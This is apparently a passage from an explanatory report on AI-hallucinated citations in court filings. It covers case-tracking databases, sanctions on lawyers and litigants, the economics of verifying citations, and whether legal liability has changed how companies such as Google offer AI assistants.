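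Lawyers kept making the same mistake after the case became famous, although the programmer Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls expecting the story to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against it. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that the database had 2,334 by November 23, 2026.

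The number of cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models, but some of the decline may reflect the time it takes to find cases. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, yet the database had only 690 in mid-December 2025. The other 250 or so, apart from any decided in the last days of December, must be older cases that were added later. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

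Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analyzed the database's 1,492 American entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction, and where there was a sum of money, the median was $3,000. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected incidents, 64% of them involving people without a lawyer.

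Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so the database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain fabrications. Charlotin told Robert that, all things considered, he doesn't think there are that many cases. Lee expected better technology to have solved the problem by now, but still considers it significant.

### Who has to check

American judges have mostly held the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for checking it, whatever tool produced the error. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, which also owns the legal research service Westlaw. The appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools, although it tested older models.

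Lawyers who share the work on a brief still have a duty to check its citations. In November 2026 a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over invented legal authorities, including a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for the errors (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). The judge fined only the other two. Some judges also want the other side to help. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, the court told all parties that it expected them to report false citations, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*.

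Penalties can be much heavier than the median. A New York judge imposed sanctions that ended a case over a lawyer's filings, and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes (So (2026), in *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

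Even a personal warning doesn't always work. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to cite invented cases again and then did so in the next sentence.

The rule for when a check is worthwhile suggests one reason. Suppose looking up a citation takes five minutes, or $25 of a lawyer's time, and always exposes a fake. If courts catch every fake and the penalty is $3,000, checking saves money on average when more than one citation in 120 is invented. If courts catch one fake in ten, it does so only when more than one in 12 is. Damage to the lawyer's reputation and to the client should make checking worthwhile at far lower rates of invention. But a lawyer who knows that AI invents cases may still not suspect a particular citation, because after months of using AI without noticing a problem, the lawyer may think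 the rate is close to zero.

People representing themselves in court may have no access to a legal database and no experience using one, so checking an assistant's answer is harder for them and less likely to expose an error.

### Whether liability has changed what companies offer

Complaints can change individual answers. TCI notes that after the Munich publishers sent Google a warning letter, the same searches produced summaries without the disputed claims. An Air Canada employee told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update its chatbot.

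There is much less evidence that liability has changed how companies build assistants or where they offer them. The sums have been tiny compared with what a large company saves on staff, and Google still shows AI Overviews. Blanchard and colleagues describe companies connecting chatbots to verified documents and having people review some answers, but a company with no fear of lawsuits might do the same to keep its customers. Apple withdrew its news summaries after public complaints, not a court order. So far, companies seem to have held back more features to protect their reputations than because of the law.

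In the legal profession, sanctions fall on the people who use AI tools, not the companies that make them. This gives the companies only an indirect reason to improve, through customers who refuse to buy a tool that could get them fined. The sanctions have created some demand for checking. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, and one American state is changing its court rules to make anyone filing a document confirm that the authorities it cites exist. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule for AI but decided against it.

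The German rulings could have a larger effect because they hold the company that runs the model liable. If the Federal Court of Justice upholds direct liability, researchers could compare Germany with a country that has no such rule, measuring how often AI Overviews appear for searches about businesses. A drop only in Germany would be good evidence that liability restricts where companies offer AI.

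Such a drop wouldn't necessarily be good for users. TCI points out that Google could avoid most of these lawsuits by preventing its AI from making any negative statement about a company. Someone who received a suspicious email and asked whether it was a scam would then get no useful answer, even if the model had correctly identified it as one.
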